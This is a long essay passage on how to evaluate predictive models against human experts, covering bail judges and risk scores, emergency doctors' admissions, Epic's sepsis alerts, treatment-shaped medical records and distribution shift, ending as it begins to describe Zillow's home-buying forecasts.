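D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the problem of selective labels arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve. The missing outcomes can also make a model look better than it is. If judges notice something menacing about a few defendants with low risk scores and jail them, the low-scoring defendants who remain free will behave well, and anyone who looks only at them will credit the score for risks that the judges spotted.

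Researchers cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but they can partly get round this because many courts assign cases to judges by rota, and so almost at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of his. Researchers know how all 900 behaved, so they can remove the 100 that a model rates most dangerous and compare the remaining 800 with the 800 whom the strict judge released. If the model's 800 committed fewer crimes, the model chose the extra people to jail better than the strict judge did. This method can test only policies at least as strict as the lenient judge's, because researchers still don't know how the 100 people she jailed would have behaved.

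*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a learned model with bail judges and had to account for facts that only the judges could see. In one simulation, releasing defendants in the order of the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains could be achieved while jailing substantially fewer African-American and Hispanic defendants. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded from it that one of the judges' main problems was treating noise as information.

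These results come from simulations, not from a court that adopted the model. They still make it hard to believe that the average judge's extra knowledge outweighs the errors that come with it. But the study compared the model with judges who had not seen its predictions. A judge who starts from a good prediction and departs from it only occasionally might do better than either the model or a judge working without it.

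### Sixty-two judges with a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule a risk score for any reason. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region, from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's simple risk score added up points for such things as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommended jail for the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants. The judges jailed 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended jailing.

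The comparison is unusually fair in this city because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They therefore cannot legitimately override the score to serve goals it leaves out.

Some judges overrode the score because they were more lenient or stricter than its designers, which doesn't show how well they predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. Most defendants are in both groups. The groups differ only because the judge released some defendants with high scores and jailed an equal number with low ones. She beats the score only if the high-scoring defendants she released behaved better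 than the low-scoring ones she jailed would have.

That last quantity is missing because of selective labels, so the team estimated it from the differences between judges. For all the defendants below a given score, they plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate of those released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent, where no outcomes would be missing. Many judges released nearly everybody with a low score, so the team did not have to extend the line far.

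Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. They also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points against 6 for the first. Still, the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody had been released. The judges' choice of whom to jail seems to have done little or nothing to prevent the release of the more dangerous defendants.

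The result held when the team counted only violent crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The city's points system was not a particularly good model, and when the team replaced it with a more sophisticated learned one, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the score. This does not seem to have been luck, because the judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. They overrode the score about as often as their colleagues, and they did not differ significantly in years of experience, politics or legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

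### What the better judges attended to

The better and worse judges treated the score's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. Each judge received a report that also described the charges in detail and noted facts such as homelessness, signs of mental illness or the lack of a telephone number. Worse judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whom court staff had marked as having an aggravating factor, such as being a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

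The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while out on bail, usually after a different judge had released them. Over the next four shifts after such a case, the worse judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the fall in releases brought no detectable improvement in the behaviour of the defendants who were released.

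In a survey of 28 of the judges, the worse ones gave more weight to a defendant's race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also more likely to release people on condition that they accept supervision or treatment for addiction, whereas the worse judges relied more on cash bail.

Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. They could not measure each judge's performance precisely, so they put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90 per cent probability that he or she did worse than the score. Some judges in that group therefore probably did worse than the score too, although the group as a whole reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points. Part of the group's advantage could also come from preventing crimes, for example by sending addicted defendants to treatment when releasing them, whereas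 the score only predicts misconduct.

The study also does not test the knowledge that defenders of judicial discretion usually have in mind. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what a judge can see but a score cannot reflect. The judges in the city Angelova studied had context that the score lacked, but nearly all of it was on paper. They generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything.

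Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the wider evidence comparing judges with algorithms is mixed. An experiment can give people and a model the same case file, but this removes details a real judge would notice. Court records keep those details but have selective labels. The review reports AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial risk tools, so there should be room for a judge to add something.

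Studies in other fields also disagree. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation hired worse employees. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more about when to depart from them.

### Testing whether doctors know something extra

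Comparing an expert's accuracy with a model's cannot show whether the expert has useful information that the model lacks. Suppose an outcome depends equally on a blood result, which the model has, and on something the doctor learns by talking to the patient. The doctor knows both but classes each only as good or bad, and is a little inconsistent from day to day. She can easily be less accurate than a model that uses the blood result precisely, even though she has information that a model cannot get from blood results.

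In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) present a test that detects whether an expert uses information the model lacks, even when the expert predicts less accurately than the model. They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. A standard aid for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Under clinical guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

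The team treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would come to harm. They counted a patient as harmed if he or she needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients met this definition.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
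| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

On these figures, the hospital could admit everyone who scores above 1 and do about as well as its doctors, with fewer unnecessary admissions.

The test compares pairs of patients who are identical on all nine inputs. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond those inputs, any difference in how they treat the two patients is arbitrary, so swapping the two decisions should be as likely to correct an error as to create one. A swap changes the number of errors only when the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two came to harm.

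Alur and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the nine inputs, so no model trained on those inputs could have told the patients in a pair apart. In 44 pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two came to harm. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who came to harm. If they had been choosing arbitrarily, this would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

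Alur and colleagues do not identify what the doctors knew, but they mention blood thinners as one possibility. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not include them. A patient's electronic record may not list them either, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

One weakness of the result is that admission may itself affect the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed is more likely to have an urgent procedure than an identical patient at home, and the study counts that procedure as harm. Some of the 42 pairs may therefore reflect what happened after admission rather than what the doctor foresaw. The researchers reduce this problem by counting returns to hospital, and they note that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, but they still list the problem as a limitation. To undermine the finding, though, it would have to explain nearly all of a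 very lopsided result, which seems unlikely.

Doctors can pass this test and still make overrides that do not improve predictions. Passing shows that they know something, but the override condition also requires them to use it selectively. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, argue that clinicians supply information that no table of frequencies contains, but that a fixed rule, not the clinician, should combine it with everything else and make the final decision. In one of their studies, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgements, much as with Einhorn's pathologists.

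It makes sense for a hospital to record which patients take blood thinners and add this to the model's inputs, because enough patients take them for the computer to find the right weight. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest adding to the score the facts that the better judges used. But if only 3 patients in 10,000 have a condition, the records contain too few cases to fit a weight, and a person who understands the condition has to decide what it means for the prediction.

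### More information, no better predictions

Experts who know more about a case than the model does do not necessarily predict it better. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues at Stanford (2025) trained a model on 3,472 past orders to predict whether an expensive genetic test for blood cancers would find a harmful mutation, so that doctors could avoid ordering it when the answer was already fairly clear. They then ran the model in the hospital's live records system. For new orders, they asked the haematologists who wanted the test for their own estimate before the result came back, and also asked independent haematologists.

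The model had only structured data such as age, earlier diagnoses and blood counts. The haematologists also had clinic notes, pathology reports and scans, and could draw on direct contact with patients. Yet the model's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the doctors who had ordered the test and 0.72 for the independent doctors.

The trial was small, and the model's true AUROC could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.66 and 0.87. Any advantage from the extra information was too small for a trial of this size to detect, but that does not show that the model and the doctors were equally good. The trial is also limited by selective labels, because the researchers knew the results only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. Neither the model nor the haematologists had to make predictions for patients whose doctors had not thought of it.

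One of the independent doctors later reviewed a sample of cases in which the model and a haematologist strongly disagreed. Some disagreements were matters of judgement. In others, the patient had already had a genetic test, but the result was in free text or in another hospital's records, where the model could not read it. An earlier test result is close to a broken leg, because anyone who finds it knows roughly what it means. A doctor who overrode the model only after finding such a result would probably do well.

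Some outcomes are hard to predict even with very good data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams of scientists built models to predict children's life outcomes, such as their school grades at fifteen. They had a rich, high-quality dataset that followed the children from birth to age nine. According to Manley's *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (2020), even the best models were not very accurate, and they were only marginally better than a simple linear model with four variables chosen by an expert in the field.

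Perhaps the missing facts existed and the survey didn't cover them. A social worker who knew the family might have noticed a teacher who took an interest in the child, or a parent about to lose a job. But, as with the Pennsylvania parolees, much of what decides the outcome happens after the prediction is made. The challenge did not include social workers, so we can't tell from it how much each explanation contributes. It shows, however, that a model's poor accuracy is not enough to justify overriding it. A rule that is often wrong leaves more room for improvement, but an expert can improve on it only by knowing something that predicts the outcome better.

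### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often cannot say why a case feels different, so a colleague has no specific fact to check. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and others who decide well under pressure, agreed on two requirements for trusting such feelings. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to be reliable evidence of what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice in it with prompt and clear feedback. The expert's confidence is not a good guide to whether the feeling deserves trust.

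The haematologists come closest to meeting both conditions, because mutations affect blood counts in fairly consistent ways and every test the haematologists order returns a result. They predicted those results well, but so did the model. A learned model also needs a regular environment and many recorded outcomes, so the conditions that suit training an expert's intuition often suit training a model too. The expert's advantage then has to come from facts that nobody entered in the database.

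Emergency doctors only partly meet the conditions. Internal bleeding follows regular patterns, but specialists take over the patients these doctors admit, and patients sent home may return when somebody else is on duty or go to another hospital, so a doctor could discharge the wrong patient and never hear about it. Children's life outcomes follow such weak patterns that better feedback would probably not help much.

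Bail judges work under some of the worst conditions for learning. They never find out what the people they jail would have done if released, and when a released defendant commits another crime, the case usually goes to a different judge. Much of the feedback they do get is about crimes by strangers, and the worse judges overreacted to it. We should not expect experience to improve prediction in work like this, and in Angelova's data it did not. Kahneman and Klein's conditions do not explain why some judges did better, since those judges worked in the same court with the same poor feedback.

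Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, including the facts about them that the score leaves out. That would be more feedback than judges get now, but judges who see only failures could learn to jail more people. To learn whether her overrides improve on the score, a judge would also need to hear about the people she released against its recommendation who came back to court and stayed out of trouble.

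## Models trained on records that treatment has shaped

Medical records usually show what happened to the patient, whereas court records lack outcomes for the defendants whom judges jailed. But a doctor had already acted to change the patient's outcome. A model fitted to medical records therefore predicts how patients fare with the care they got, while the hospital may need to know how they would fare without it.

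Practitioners also affect the inputs. A doctor who suspects a serious infection orders certain tests and drugs, and these orders enter the record before anyone confirms the diagnosis. If the orders are among a model's inputs, its alarm may only reflect the doctor's existing suspicion. Such a model can look accurate on past records and still give useless or dangerous advice.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

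In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's chance of dying, so doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through so many fitted weights that a doctor can't tell what any one of them means. On one set of records they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

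The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules anyone could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for this explanation, but it makes medical sense. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the intensive care they needed.

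Suppose that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die, and that those with asthma have a 5 per cent death rate in intensive care but would have a 20 per cent death rate at home. Nearly all the asthma patients in the records went to intensive care, so the model predicts a 5 per cent risk for them, below the overall rate. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs the 20 per cent figure, which the records don't contain.

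Testing the model on patients held back from training would not have exposed the problem, because doctors had sent those with asthma to intensive care as well. A prediction of 5 per cent would therefore have been right. Correcting the asthma rule would probably have made the model look slightly less accurate.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they were trained on the same patients. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't see which other patterns needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received intensive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern,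 but a doctor could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a model that was both readable and accurate. It has the form

log odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

The model has a curve *f* for each input, and a doctor can look at each curve separately. Adding 1 to the total of the curves' values multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which raises a 10 per cent risk to about 23 per cent. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and is hard to read. The differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the other two on these records.

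The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care, a problem the original project had not noticed. Patients who had not had a kidney test were also given a lower predicted risk, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

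A readable model lets a doctor see that the asthma term has the wrong sign, but if the records contain few asthma patients treated at home, she can't tell from them how large the correction should be. Removing asthma from the inputs and refitting the model may not help, because related inputs, such as wheezing, can take over part of its effect. Doctors could recognise the asthma error because it contradicted what they already knew. The model's curve for age also has a small jump in risk at about 86, but nobody could say whether it came from chance, from the patients' health or from doctors treating the very old differently.

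### Predictions that make themselves come true

If doctors do treat patients over 85 less vigorously, a model trained on the results will predict a high risk of death for those patients. Doctors who see the prediction may then conclude that vigorous treatment is pointless. If they withhold it, the patients will continue to die at a high rate and the prediction will remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that a model can stay accurate after a hospital adopts it even though its use harms patients.

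In a made-up example, a hospital gives every patient with a certain cancer a demanding course of radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 60 die within a year, and of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 30 die. A model fitted to these records correctly assigns the two groups risks of 60 and 30 per cent. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted risk is above 50 per cent, assuming they have little to gain. But radiotherapy works well on fast-growing tumours, and without it 80 of every 100 patients who have them die within a year.

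| | Deaths, fast-growing | Deaths, slow-growing | All deaths | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (all treated) | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 | 0.65 |
| After the model (fast-growing untreated) | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 110 | 0.75 |

The policy causes 20 additional deaths, yet the model's AUROC rises. Patients with high scores now die more often than before, so the scores better separate those who die from those who survive.

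Checking calibration would show that something had changed, since the model predicted a death rate of 60 per cent but 80 per cent of the patients died. But the hospital could easily conclude that the model had underestimated the danger, and retrain it on the new records. The model would then correctly predict a death rate of 80 per cent, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger. The recent records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital could not detect the mistake from them.

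Conversely, a useful model can appear less accurate once it is in use. Suppose an alarm sounds for 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help, and the nurses who respond prevent 20 of those cases. Only 10 of the 100 then deteriorate, and the alarm's positive predictive value drops from 30 to 10 per cent because the nurses acted on it. In general, if a group's death rate matches the model's prediction both before and after the hospital starts using the model, the death rate has not changed, and the model has neither helped nor harmed the group as a whole.

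The asthma rule would have failed more visibly. If the hospital had sent those patients home, their death rate would have risen from 5 to 20 per cent, and anyone monitoring the model would have seen patients it rated low-risk dying. A safer and more informative check is to show doctors the predictions for a random half of patients and compare outcomes between the two halves.

### An alarm that followed the doctors

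Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It kills many hospital patients, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm.

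In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but identified only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent. Its AUROC was 0.63. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The review pooled independent tests and found an AUROC of 0.65.

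Doctors usually acted before the model raised an alarm. Of the patients with sepsis it caught, only 183, or 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics. One likely reason is that the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company lists medication orders among the model's roughly 50 variables.

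A model that predicts sepsis only from whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics would have an AUROC of 0.85 if doctors ordered them for 80 per cent of patients who turn out to have sepsis and 10 per cent of the others. But before any doctor has ordered antibiotics, every patient would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available when a prediction could help.

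Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They calculated the AUROC three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 |

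The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (lactate builds up when organs are short of oxygen). In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says she suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

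Part of the drop may instead be due to having fewer test results early in a stay. But an AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, so whatever the cause, the model could not help a doctor who did not already suspect sepsis.

Results from two emergency departments in Houston were similar. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits in 2023. Among patients who had both an alarm and sepsis, the alarm came after the onset of sepsis in half the cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6 per cent of alarms were followed by sepsis within six hours. The figure rises to 31.4 per cent if one includes every alarm for a patient who had sepsis at any time in the stay, but that counts alarms that came too late as successes.

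### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

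Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at four American health systems, each of which had trained it locally. They set the alarm at each system to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. They also recalculated the AUROC using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

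| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before doctors' first order | Alarms correct | Score that triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 35 |

Version 2 largely resolves the two most serious criticisms of version 1. It is more accurate than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters, with 7 to 14 per cent of its alarms correct. It also no longer depends on doctors having recognised sepsis first. At Michigan, the AUROC before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis was 0.47 for version 1 in Kamran's study and is 0.80 for version 2, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. In the cases version 2 caught, its alarm typically sounded 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the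 health system.

The criticism that most alarms are false still stands, since between 74 and 87 per cent were false even with local training. A better AUROC does not solve this problem. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

These percentages also count each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If each high score is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alarms, which reduces the number of alarms but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

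In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between the two ways of counting. They tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospital encounters in the Boston area. Counted by patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alarms for every true one. Counted by prediction, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one. When they simulated silencing the alarm for eight hours after each warning, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms often silenced later true ones.

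Counting by patient makes the model look better than it is, as Tuttle and colleagues explain. For a patient with sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them. Counting by prediction avoids these problems, but the result depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. This second method is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alarm.

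Version 2 also cannot help some patients, because Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases from patient records, using one of several definitions. The disagreement over version 1 was partly about which definition to use. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise for identifying sepsis.

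*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored the same predictions under three definitions of sepsis. The predictions covered 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, which had trained version 2 of the model on its own patients. The last column gives the share of alarms that were correct at a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

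| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model was trained on cases that met Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients best under SEP-1. Fewer of its alarms were correct under SEP-1, mainly because that definition counts fewer than half as many cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 even though, at the same hospitals, 94 per cent of the model's alarms are false under another definition.

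The choice of patients matters as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Dutta and colleagues also tested whether version 2 relies on doctors' suspicions. Leaving out predictions made after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC under Sepsis-3. This offers only limited reassurance, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates onset from the culture or the antibiotics, so for patients with sepsis, most of the predictions they meant to remove were already excluded.

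The lactate test is a stricter check, because in Kamran's data it was the most common first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. The model may still draw on doctors' suspicions, since its inputs still include medicines given and procedures performed. But another measure, which summarises the share of correct alarms over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and it should have fallen if the model had only lost useful clues. The restriction may instead have left patients who were more often septic and harder to tell apart, like those admitted from the emergency department. At the four health systems in the other 2026 validation, a cut-off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC by 0.02 at most. Version 2 therefore mostly avoids the problem of copying doctors,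 though the evidence is slightly less clear than either study's headline figures suggest.

Sepsis-3 has another weakness that better inputs can't fix. It counts a patient as having suspected infection only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If every doctor misses a case of sepsis, which is when a hospital would most want an alarm, the records show a patient without sepsis and any alarm counts as false.

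The definition can also make a late warning look early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. An alarm three hours before the official onset would therefore have come four hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

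### Whether the alarm helps patients

The four health systems were already using version 2 when researchers measured its accuracy. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the records may then show sepsis, and the alarm counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results. They note that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived, and version 1 had been raising alarms before it, so the effect is probably small. But any effect would favour version 2 in the comparison, because version 1 was by then running silently. At Mass General Brigham, doctors never saw the scores, so the accuracy measured there does not have this problem.

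Neither of these validations measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues mention a study of version 1 in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower after an alarm was introduced, but they give it little weight. The study identified patients from billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

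A randomised trial avoids that problem. Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control describes one in which 598 emergency patients received either standard care alone or standard care plus an Epic sepsis warning that also went to the department's pharmacist. Patients with the warning got antibiotics after an average of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others, with no increase in harmful effects. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist's involvement together, so it can't show how much the model contributed. But it suggests that even a mediocre prediction can speed up treatment if it reaches someone who will act on it.

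In August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. When they switch to version 2, they could do so ward by ward in random order and compare how soon patients get antibiotics and how many survive under each version.

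## Recommendations under unfamiliar conditions

A sepsis model trained at one hospital may do worse at another, where the patients are older or the doctors order different tests. It may also do worse at the same hospital five years later. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Recht's calculation works only to the extent that the future resembles the past, so distribution shift is where critics of learned models most expect experts to do better.

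### How conditions change

Suppose a bank fits a model to ten years of loans and then opens branches in a university town, where many applicants are younger than almost anyone in its records. The number of people in each group, *n*(*x*) in Recht's derivation, has changed, but the share of each group who default, *q*(*x*), has not. The predictions are still right for groups with plenty of past cases. But the bank has hardly any records of 19-year-olds with no credit history, so its prediction for them comes from a formula fitted almost entirely to other people.

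A recession changes *q*(*x*) itself. Applicants look the same on paper, but more of them lose their jobs and default, so the model is wrong even about the groups for which it has the most records. Narayanan and Salganik (2020) discuss such changes as drift in *Limits to prediction*, an introduction to a Princeton course, and suggest that influenza models built before 2020 may need adjusting because covid-19 changed how people respond to epidemics.

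People may also react to the model. If applicants learn that the score favours people without an overdraft, some will close theirs the week before applying. They join a group with a low default rate without becoming any more likely to repay, so the group's default rate rises.

The bank can spot the younger applicants on the day they apply by comparing their inputs with its records. A changed default rate takes longer to detect because borrowers take time to default, and by then the bank has lent to many more people using the old predictions.

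### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Some models fail under new conditions because they relied on a pattern that held only under the old ones. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine might print a small mark in the corner of each image. A model trained to detect pneumonia could score well by relying on the mark, because these patients have pneumonia more often. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model would do well on new images from the same hospital but fail at a clinic that uses one machine for everybody.

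In other cases, several rules fit the records equally well. Suppose that house prices and rents have both risen by 1 per cent a month for years. One model adds 1 per cent to last month's price, and another multiplies the current rent by 200. For a house that cost £200,000 last month and now rents for £1,010, both predict £202,000. If rents then stop rising, the first model predicts £204,020 for the following month and the second still predicts £202,000. The developers could not settle which to use by collecting more records from the steady years. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

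### Zillow's offers

Zillow, an American property website, built a business on forecasts of house prices. From 2018 its Zillow Offers unit bought homes for cash and resold them some months later. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said that it had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", and that this required accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had to predict each home's resale price and offer enough below it to cover costs. It aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even, so a forecast error of a few per cent could make it miss that target.

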